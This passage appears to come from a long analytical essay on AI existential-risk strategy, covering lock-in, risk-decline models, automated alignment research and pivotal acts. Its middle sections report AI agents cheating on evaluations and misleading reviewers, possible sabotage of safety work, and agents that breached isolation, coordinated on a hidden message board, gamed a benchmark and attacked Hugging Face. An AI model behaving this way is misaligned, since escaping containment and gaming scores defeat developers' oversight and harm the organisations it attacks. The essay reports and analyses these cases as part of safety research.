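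This could change if a powerful actor or coalition understood how new forces arise, cared about the distant future, and could coordinate well enough to act on what it knew. It could then prevent any new force from gaining influence without its approval. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this shift the Choice Transition. They think it is very likely to happen eventually, is unlikely ever to be reversed, and could go very well or very badly.

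One objection to existential security as a goal is that an authority able to maintain it could probably also stop a movement for reform. To keep existential risk permanently low, the authority would have to spot new dangers early and stop them, whether they came from a new technology, a hostile state or a fanatical movement. The AI tools for foresight and negotiation that Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob promoted would bring existential security closer, but a small clique could use them too. AI may also concentrate power directly, because elites have less reason to share power with workers they no longer need.

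AI could then make the result last. Rulers die and their successors change their minds, but an AI charged with enforcing a constitution could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare itself with them to check that its goals had not changed. Even someone who held power only briefly might be able to make the result last. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who is secure for only ten years but uses that time to secure another twenty, and gets AGI within those twenty years.

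Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say, however, that many people with different aims could steer together, without a dictator, and that a liberal democracy with well-informed voters would be compatible with the transition. New ideas could still change society, provided people understood and accepted them before they became very influential. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition can form before anyone can seize control alone. They doubt that this is feasible today, but think it may become feasible in time.

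In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three conditions that could each stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defenders. The last two don't need a single ruler. But decentralized protection can also lock in the future. Stars are so far apart that a group might be able to hold a star system against far richer attackers. If so, the first group to arrive could keep it indefinitely, along with their values and form of government. Carried that far, Buterin's approach could produce many small lock-ins instead of one.

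A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could steer permanently, because that would require controlling every kind of competition forever, including competition inside the steering institutions. People learn partly by trying things and keeping what works, so a civilization that still wanted to improve would keep reintroducing blind selection. If the commenter is right, both bad regimes and existential security are less permanent than they look.

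This objection challenges the goal most directly, because Ord wants safety to last. Carlsmith leaves permanent safety out of his plan for a related reason. Requiring people to renew safeguards regularly would be a compromise, and *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests renewal clauses for major treaties. But people might repeal a safeguard they still need, and even a small chance of that in each century would add up.

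The most promising reply is to make as little as possible permanent. Bostrom says his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle international disputes that could end in devastation. A permanent ban on engineered plagues would leave later generations free to change almost everything else. But it would be hard to keep an institution with that much power to such a short list of tasks. Giving up on security wouldn't remove the problem either, since someone with worse intentions might shape the future instead.

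### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad grants Ord's supporters most of their ethical assumptions and asks whether risk will ever fall. Carl Sagan popularized the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will end if people learn to manage their new powers. Thorstad shows that the case for prioritizing existential risk reduction depends heavily on this idea.

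Suppose every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which at a risk of 20% is only four centuries' worth. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but change nothing later. They prevent extinction with probability fr, and what they save is worth v/r on average, so the benefit is

fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the same cut prevents more of it, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter.

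The result changes if the danger passes. Let n be the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and s the risk in each century after them. The benefit becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] + fr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The second term is the value of a safer future multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it. If the risk is 20% per century, this term shrinks by a fifth with each additional dangerous century. The table shows Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life at today's value.

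| Risk per century afterward | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The bottom row is very demanding. Ord estimates natural risks alone at 0.01%, so reaching that level would require people to remove nearly all the risk they create themselves. Thorstad compares the left side of the table to the situation of someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can then expect a long life. That person should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

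These figures cover only a reduction in this century's risk, but existential security aims to bring about the later fall in risk. If the risk dropped to 0.1% right after this century, the future would be worth about 800 centuries instead of four. Raising the chance of that drop by one percentage point would then be worth about eight centuries, or eighty times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth in a world that stays dangerous. The mathematics is therefore a good argument for making lasting safety the goal, and against routes that only get humanity through the next few decades.

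It does require that somebody can bring about the fall, which Thorstad doubts. Even a 90% cut in the risk of every future century, from 20% to 2%, would be worth only 45 centuries in his simple model. He finds the usual reasons for expecting a deeper fall too weak:

- *Wisdom.* Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain 5% of the world's people, so if they came to care about everyone, they would care about at most twenty times as many. He also expects voters to reject governments much more patient than themselves.
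- *Wealth.* Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most people who fear existential catastrophe blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also aim them at it.
- *Settling space.* Colonies would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are a tiny part of the risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

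Thorstad's reply about unity leaves out that countries that cooperate may not only care about more people but can also do things none of them could do alone, such as enforcing a worldwide limit on AI training. Lasting institutions and a limited stock of new dangers, which Ord hopes for, could also help. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that any of this would reduce risk as far and as soon as the case requires.

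Doubt about whether existential risk will fall lowers the value of safety work but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries, and a 90% chance that it never drops. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain never to drop. Thorstad concludes that in the latter case, altruists should give more weight to people alive now. Some safety work could still be worthwhile for their sake, since an existential catastrophe this century could kill them.

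In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of one entity able to manage every risk. He leaves it out because it raises too many questions for a single paper. Carlsmith and other writers on AI strategy rely on some version of this argument. A single controlling entity would be the clearest way to make risk fall and stay low, but it is also what people who worry about lock-in fear most. Treaties and widespread defenses would leave people freer to change course, but they are less certain to hold for thousands of years.

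## Whether AI is useful for safety work before it is dangerous

Every plan that relies on AI labor to reduce existential risk needs something like Carlsmith's "sweet spot", where AIs can help a great deal but can't yet take over. MIRI wants a halt partly because it doubts that people can count on such a sweet spot. When Carlsmith listed the objections in early 2025, both sides had arguments but little evidence. Experiments in 2026 support optimism about AI's usefulness for safety work that a test can score, but pessimism about much of the rest.

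### Six ways it could fail

Carlsmith considers three objections fundamental, because they question whether the strategy could work even in principle:

- *Evaluation failures.* People can't get good safety work out of an AI if they can't tell good work from bad. If this objection is right, laboratories will have plenty of polished research, competent reviewers will disagree about which of it is sound, and mistakes will come to light only after someone has relied on them.
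- *Differential sabotage.* An AI that wants power does worse work on safety than on other things, because it doesn't want people to succeed in controlling it. The sign would be a gap between equally hard tasks. A merely clumsy AI would make as many mistakes when speeding up a training run as when designing a test for deception, while a saboteur would make more in the test.
- *Dangerous rogue options.* Any AI able to help much could also disempower humanity, so people would have to align it before they could use it safely. Each model that was good enough for serious research would then also be too much for the measures meant to contain it.

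People could misjudge AIs' safety research even if no AI tried to mislead them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AIs helps align the next. If AIs and people find no solution, at least they know they have failed. An unnoticed mistake in convincing research is much worse, because people will then build the next generation believing it is safe.

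Extra AI reviewers may not help much, because AIs with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. If each of ten reviewers misses a fatal flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten million cases. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all ten share, all ten miss it in about one case in ten.

Carlsmith's other objections are practical. AIs may gain the skills needed for safety research much later than those that speed up capabilities research. AI progress would then accelerate while safety researchers continued at roughly their old pace. A company may also get useful AIs but build dangerous ones before the useful ones have finished the safety work. Or companies may have both the AIs and the time, but spend nearly all their computing power on something else. He adds in a footnote that people who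 hand this work to AIs may come to depend on them and understand less of what they are trying to control.

### Work that a test can score

AIs have done best on problems with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one, which resembles the position people would be in with a superintelligence. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as one trained on the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They outperformed the human researchers who had worked on the same problem.

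Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior for which public tests exist, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each one, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the misbehavior out of a small open model. They worked like this:

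1. An AI reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far. It then proposes a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any result.
2. Other AIs check that the code matches the paper, uses no test questions and doesn't copy answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety tests, and disqualifies the method if the model has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
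5. The AI posts the result where the other four can read it and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the geometric mean, across tests, of the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This makes it hard to score well by fitting one test.

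For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the AIs never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehavior in nearly all the simulated conversations that an auditing program used to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for the same tests. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the AIs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AIs closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

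This comparison favors the AIs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The AIs tried roughly 150 methods per problem and learned from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. The simulated conversations don't have this bias because nobody used them to choose a method.

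When Chen and colleagues gave AIs a researcher's idea as a starting point, they did no better than AIs that chose their own direction. The human contribution that mattered was deciding what to measure. An AI also costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so five of them working for two days cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips they use for training.

The AIs tended to choose similar methods, though. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This similarity did no harm here because the tests would have exposed a bad approach, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about it where no such test exists.

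Carlsmith's safety loop requires AIs to help align more capable ones, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on simulated audits for the ten problems, close to the released version's 72%. The audits cover only those ten problems, so they don't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training. The method also wouldn't help with misbehavior that first appears in more capable models, because nobody would have a test for it yet.

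Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its method. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The cheating also provides little evidence about differential sabotage, because these AIs were trying to look successful at safety research, and nobody compared them with AIs doing equally hard capabilities research.

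### Work that people have to judge

Some of the most important questions have no score, such as whether a safety method that works today will still work on an AI that could take over. Even where a score exists, people may struggle to follow what the AIs have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the records often got the wrong impression. Some AIs cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and they often misunderstood the task's purpose.

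*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AIs can tell a promising safety project from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence. The best AI, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

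Flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 did barely better than guessing. The other models' scores were consistent with chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The rerun is too small to prove that AIs are getting worse at this, but it gives no evidence that the skill comes automatically with greater capability.

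Some of the failure looks fixable. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the errors would be systematic. Baig and colleagues found that AIs gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, even though the AIs' instructions warned against this. Scores on the same 18 pairs rose by 17 points when the AIs weren't shown the question.

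The figures for people are more worrying. Before the discussions, and without any selection for confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% applies only to the clearest cases, and agreement doesn't guarantee that the preferred project would have turned out better. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and noted that Fable 5 apparently couldn't search the web, so neither may have given a considered opinion. Still, if experts agree this little about which projects are worth doing, they will find it hard to check an AI that chooses projects for them. Their disagreement supports Carlsmith's first objection more directly than the AIs' low scores do.

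AIs seem to do better at criticizing finished work. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished research without knowing which were written by AI. They preferred the AI's reviews to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases. An AI judge also preferred them, but that is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. The editors' judgments have limits too, since editors can prefer a thorough review that overlooks a fatal error.

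In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes using the work AIs are already good at to make the rest easier to check. AIs would run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate research, understand how AIs reach their answers and detect scheming. Better checks would let people trust AIs with questions whose answers can't be scored. His target is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The AIs of 2026 may come close to that on problems like Chen and colleagues' ten, but are far from it in choosing what to work on. Carlsmith thinks such research would be valuable even if it never reached the target, partly because it could produce evidence of danger that might persuade governments to hold AI back.

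### Do the skills for capabilities research arrive first?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AIs choose experiments in AI research, using eight open-ended problems such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the experiments, with 40 hours on a single chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the paper compares the AIs with the best expert attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above 1, the experts' level.

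Next to TASTE, this looks like the uneven arrival that Carlsmith feared, with AIs better than experts at capabilities research but hardly better than chance at safety research, though the two tests differ in too many other ways to establish that. In TasteVal, the AI works on a problem, sees how each experiment turns out, can change course, and is scored on its results. In TASTE, it gives a single opinion on a plan it never sees carried out, and is scored on whether it agrees with people. Baig and colleagues also didn't test Opus 5.5, and TasteVal itself includes some safety work, such as making models resist adversarial prompts.

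Chen and colleagues' results are also evidence that the difference isn't between safety and capabilities, because their AIs did very well at safety research that came with a score. AIs have trouble choosing questions in other fields too. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. However, choosing questions isn't always the weak point. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs' proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and found that the AIs matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

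AIs therefore seem to be ahead where feedback is quick and clear, whether the subject is safety or capabilities. That could still favor capabilities, if less of safety research is like this. If AIs do a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

If AIs took over half of safety research and 90% of capabilities research, and did both a hundred times as fast as people, safety research would move about twice as fast as before and capabilities research about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AIs would only double the pace of safety research, because people would still take just as long to do their half. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot, so people still limit the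 pace of capabilities research too.

Researchers could test uneven arrival more fairly by having the same AIs choose from matched sets of safety and capabilities proposals, then carrying out enough of the projects to see which choices were right. They could look for differential sabotage in the same experiment.

TasteVal also bears on whether there will be enough time for safety work. Since December 2025, the best AIs' efficiency at reaching good results has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. If AIs were useful for safety work but not yet dangerous only while their efficiency rose fourfold, that period would last six months at the current rate. The quality of their final results, however, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the efficiency trend continued and also applied inside the leading laboratories, the median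 date for superintelligence in one existing forecasting model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028.

There is less evidence about investment. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI companies are concentrating on automating capabilities research, which already has benchmarks and companies selling training tasks, and that safety research needs more of both. Chen and colleagues' AIs cost little to run, so the scarcer resource is probably people who can turn a vague worry into a good test.

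### The attack on Hugging Face

For the sweet spot to exist, AIs must also be unable to disempower humanity. The most serious public evidence about what AIs do when their containment fails comes from OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research.

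OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt writes that within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators thought the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test more than to steal the answers.

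The attack shows that the upper limit of the sweet spot is lower than people assumed. It doesn't prove that AIs had already passed that limit, because breaking into a company for a better score is far less dangerous than disempowering humanity. Carlsmith's definition allows for countermeasures, and OpenAI relied on isolation as one of them. Isolation failed against agents that were only trying to do well on a test, and agents trying to escape permanently would presumably try harder. Axios reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. In October, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

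The attack also makes the 2.4% rate of cheating among Chen and colleagues' AIs less reassuring. In July, more than half of the agents on the message board joined in. They were different models doing a different task, so the two rates aren't comparable, but a low rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

Automated safety research also needs conditions similar to those in July: many agents, a score to raise and usually some way to share findings. When Chen and colleagues took away their AIs' forum in a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the AIs closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They did only one run of each kind, but the result suggests that communication makes AI researchers more productive. Communication also let OpenAI's agents pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone, as InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How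 Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes. This is a mild version of Carlsmith's third objection, and developers will have to deal with it well before any AI can take over the world.

### The models that companies have not released

Carlsmith's capability frontier also includes models that only their developers have used. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training.

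This testimony is important because these people have seen models that outside researchers haven't, but it is imprecise. "Hard to control" could describe an agent that keeps exceeding its instructions or one that could survive and spread on the internet, and only the second comes close to Carlsmith's upper limit. It is also unclear from the report whether these models are better at safety research. If they are, the published experiments underestimate AI's usefulness as well as its danger.

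Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is right, especially if the company uses each model to build a more capable one, which it can do without releasing any of them.

### Different limits for different tasks

Carlsmith suggested that each security factor might have its own sweet spot, and this fits the evidence best. AIs can already reduce known kinds of misbehavior cheaply and make short-term forecasts about as well as the best people, and there is no public evidence that the models doing this work could disempower humanity. Their skill at finding software flaws is less reassuring, because attackers can use it too. Public models have not reached the lower limit of the sweet spot for deciding which safety research is worth doing, or whether a method will hold for a far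 more capable AI. MIRI's case against relying on AI is also strongest for these tasks.

Even for measurable problems, it is debatable whether AIs can "radically" improve safety, as Carlsmith's definition requires. Removing ten known faults with little effort would help a great deal, but the most dangerous faults may be ones nobody has thought to test for.

Outsiders can't tell whether the frontier as a whole has already passed the sweet spot. It has if an unreleased model could overcome its developer's countermeasures and disempower humanity, even though weaker models are still safe to use. Those weaker models could continue doing safety research, as Sonnet 5 did on Opus 4.8, but in the meantime people would be relying on the stronger model not to try to disempower them.

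The best approach for now is therefore to hold frontier AI capabilities roughly where they are and use the models that people can still control to develop better tests and better ways of checking research. Waiting for clear proof that models are useful for safety work but not yet dangerous would be risky, because the first models to prove useful for the hardest safety questions might already be too dangerous to use.

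## Whether gradual gains reach the endpoint of a pivotal act

If people got years of good safety work out of AIs they can control, they would have better tests, safer models, more secure software and perhaps a few treaties, but no single step would have ended the danger. Defenders of the pivotal act suspect that such gains only postpone a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on the annual risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before.

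### A cut, a delay and a decline

People use "reducing risk" for three results. A one-time cut lowers the annual risk to a new level and leaves it there, as might happen if every AI company adopted a better safety test and then stopped improving it. A delay removes the risk for some years, and then the risk returns at full strength. In a lasting decline, the risk keeps falling because each gain helps people make the next one. Carlsmith hopes his safety feedback loop will work like this.

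The table compares them using invented numbers, in a world where the annual risk of existential catastrophe starts at 5%. It shows the chance that humanity avoids such a catastrophe over a given period.

| What happens to the risk | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | practically nil |
| Halves once, to 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 8% | practically nil |
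| Disappears for ten years, then returns to 5% | 100% | 13% | 1% | practically nil |
| Falls by 30% every year | 85% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Falls by 30% a year for ten years, then stays level | 85% | 80% | 75% | 21% |

Halving the risk more than triples the chance of surviving 50 years, but the chance of survival still shrinks toward zero over longer periods. With a lasting decline in risk, it levels off at about 84%. As in Ord's example with centuries, this happens because the risks from each period add up to a limited total, here about 17%.

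After ten years the delay looks best, so a government that judged policies by their results at that point would choose the wrong one. It couldn't discover the mistake from the absence of catastrophes, because every world that has survived so far has the same record. People would need other evidence that risk is declining, such as safety methods improving faster than AI capabilities.

Some measures that appear to reduce risk only delay it. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI companies should spend only 20% of their computing power on research and training, compared with perhaps half now. He guesses this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50%. If the danger comes with each step in capability, going half as fast halves the annual risk but doubles the number of dangerous years. Twenty years at 5% annual risk and forty years at 2.5% both leave about a 36% chance of survival. The slower pace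 helps only if people use the extra time to make each step safer.

A delay can be very valuable if people use it to reduce the risk they will face afterward. Suppose they spent the ten safe years making the ten 30% cuts in risk that they would otherwise have made while in danger, and kept making cuts afterward. Their chance of surviving forever would then be 99.5% instead of 84%. If they never reduced the risk, it would be zero.

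The AI Futures Project has seen the bad version in its tabletop exercises, where people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten exercises began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A. In one, the governments restricted computing power without making AI research public. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research advanced little in several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two such games. The sequence is easy to imagine, but games reflect what their players believe, so they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

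A decline of 30% a year would also be hard to achieve, since it means cutting the risk about 35-fold in ten years. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the chance of surviving forever would be 60%, and if it fell by 5% a year, 36%. Nobody has measured the annual risk from AI or its trend.

### How often may a decisive act fail?

A pivotal act carried out today that would either remove the risk for good or cause a catastrophe would be better than the steady 30% decline if its chance of failure were below about 16%. Even a failure that did no harm itself would almost certainly be followed by a catastrophe eventually if the risk then stayed at 5%.

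Nobody can carry out such an act today, however, and the risk continues during the wait. After three years at 5% annual risk, humanity's chance of having survived is 86%. To match the gradual decline in risk, the act could then have at most a 1.5% chance of failure. After four years, even an act certain to succeed would not match it.

The act looks much better if gradual progress is slow. If gradual progress would cut annual risk by 10% a year, the act could fail 40% of the time and still do as well, and if the cut would be only 5% a year, it could fail 64% of the time. An act that fails half the time, close to the odds Yudkowsky said he would accept, is the better choice only if gradual progress would cut annual risk by less than about 7% a year.

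A pivotal act also looks better if the decline in risk stops. In the last row of the table, the risk falls for ten years and then stays at about 0.14% a year. An act available today could fail 20% of the time and still do as well as these gradual gains over 50 years. Over a thousand years, it could fail 79% of the time. Over an unlimited future, an act with any chance of permanent success would do better, because a constant annual risk leaves no chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

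That last comparison is unfair to the gradual path because it assumes a successful act works forever. Someone who shuts down every dangerous AI project still has to stop people from starting new ones, and if a risk of 0.14% a year remains, the act also belongs in the last row. The strongest argument for a decisive act is therefore that gradual gains will stall or wear away, and that argument holds only if the act's results would last longer.

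### What wears the gains away

Training a given AI takes less computing over time. Scher and colleagues point out that if the amount needed falls to a third each year, inspectors have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same level of safety. At that rate, their draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would have to drop to five after one year and one after two, and after three years even one would be too many. Restricting research could prevent this, but a few people with ordinary hardware might still develop a new kind of AI in secret.

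Cheaper training can stop the annual risk from falling even if no one relaxes their safety efforts. Suppose it raises the risk by 20% a year. Safety work then has to remove 42% of the risk every year to achieve a net fall of 30%. If it removes only 17%, the risk stays about the same. If the risk fell by 30% a year for ten years and then began to rise by 10% a year, it would return to its initial 5% about 37 years later.

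Hidden chips are a second problem. The central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power. A quantity of smuggled chips that looks trivial as a share of the world's total can therefore be large for one country.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement that both countries obey. They pause their AIs but keep adding chips, so a secret project would need less and less time to catch up with the paused frontier, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Inspectors have to watch more closely every year, which may eventually cost more than the countries are willing to pay. Cooperation can then fail before the weaker side has closed the gap.

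For example, suppose a secret project would need two years at the start of the pause, and its computing power doubles every year. If each tenfold increase in computing power makes its research five times as fast, the estimate that Forethought uses, then after five years the project would need only about two months. Inspectors who take three months to notice it would be fast enough at first but too slow after a little over four years, and Plan A's main pause is supposed to last about five.

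Freezing the number of chips would remove this time limit, but cheaper training would still impose another. Under Plan A, companies would also publish new algorithms and governments would ban the dangerous ones. The banned algorithms would accumulate, and a country that broke the deal could use all of them at once.

Kokotajlo argues that the risk of hidden projects doesn't make a deal pointless. If a project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could probably get there within months, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear the present race even more. This is a strong argument for making a deal, but it doesn't show that a deal can last for decades.

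Treaties also expire and allow countries to withdraw. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the START treaty of 1991 had a term of 15 years and allowed a country to withdraw at six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Its successor, New START, was due to expire in 2021, and its extension took effect only two days before then. Those terms suited missiles, which take years to build. By the estimates for Plan A, a country that left an AI treaty in 2033 might need only weeks to build a superintelligence. Other countries would have little time to respond after the notice period, and none if the country gave no notice.

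Finally, safety has to be maintained, and people may leave most of that work to AIs. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that increasingly powerful AIs require increasingly reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. Suppose a million AIs each have a one-in-20-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which adds up to about 5%. If the number of AIs doubles every year, each AI must become twice as safe every year to keep the total risk from rising, and nearly three times as safe to cut it by 30% a year.

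If AIs also do the monitoring, repairs and inspections, people may lose the skills to take over when those AIs fail. Some gains are more durable, such as a mathematical proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind. The proof stays valid for that version of the program, but each new version needs its own.

### Five plans and three tests

A pivotal act was supposed to stop every dangerous project, keep them all stopped for long enough, and leave people able to solve the remaining problems. The table applies these three tests to the main plans, assuming people carry out each one roughly as its supporters intend.

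| Plan | Does it stop every dangerous project? | Does the result last? | Can people solve the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's AI for AI safety | Only if all developers follow it | Carlsmith leaves this open | Yes, if AIs do good research |
| Forethought's tools | Not by themselves | Only while people use them | They help |
| d/acc | No, but people may survive some of them | Where defense has a lasting advantage | Only if the defenses come in time |
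| Plan A | Nearly all | About a decade, then AIs keep watch | Yes, with a great deal of AI help |
| MIRI's halt | Nearly all | Perhaps decades | Yes, but mostly without new AIs' help |

The three plans that need the least political agreement do worst on the first test. Carlsmith's definition of success covers only one developer. A forecasting or negotiation tool can help governments agree to stop a project but can't make them stop it.

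Buterin hopes to survive dangerous projects instead. Scher and colleagues reply that at least one new technology will almost certainly be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They support this with examples, such as biological weapons, rather than an estimate. But one such technology would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and d/acc has no fallback beyond temporary measures such as cutting the world's computing power. Even where defense wins eventually, as it may in computer security, Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AIs can attack before people have secured everything.

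Plan A and the halt do much better because inspectors look for the projects directly. The halt reaches further, since it also covers research. But its inspectors can demand access to a suspected site only if the treaty's governing council agrees unanimously. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own secret project. The other country would still have its intelligence services and whistleblowers, and it would find a refusal very suspicious, but it would learn much less than it would from an inspection.

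The second test separates Plan A from the halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, but concede that this "may not be practical". Leaders who suspected a hidden project might decide it was safer to end the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Cappelen and colleagues set a much higher standard, a ban that could protect humanity for thousands of years. They doubt that a ban on only the most powerful AIs would be clear enough, and mention outlawing machine learning or even programming languages. That standard is right for a permanent ban but too strict for a halt, which has to last only until people can safely resume development.

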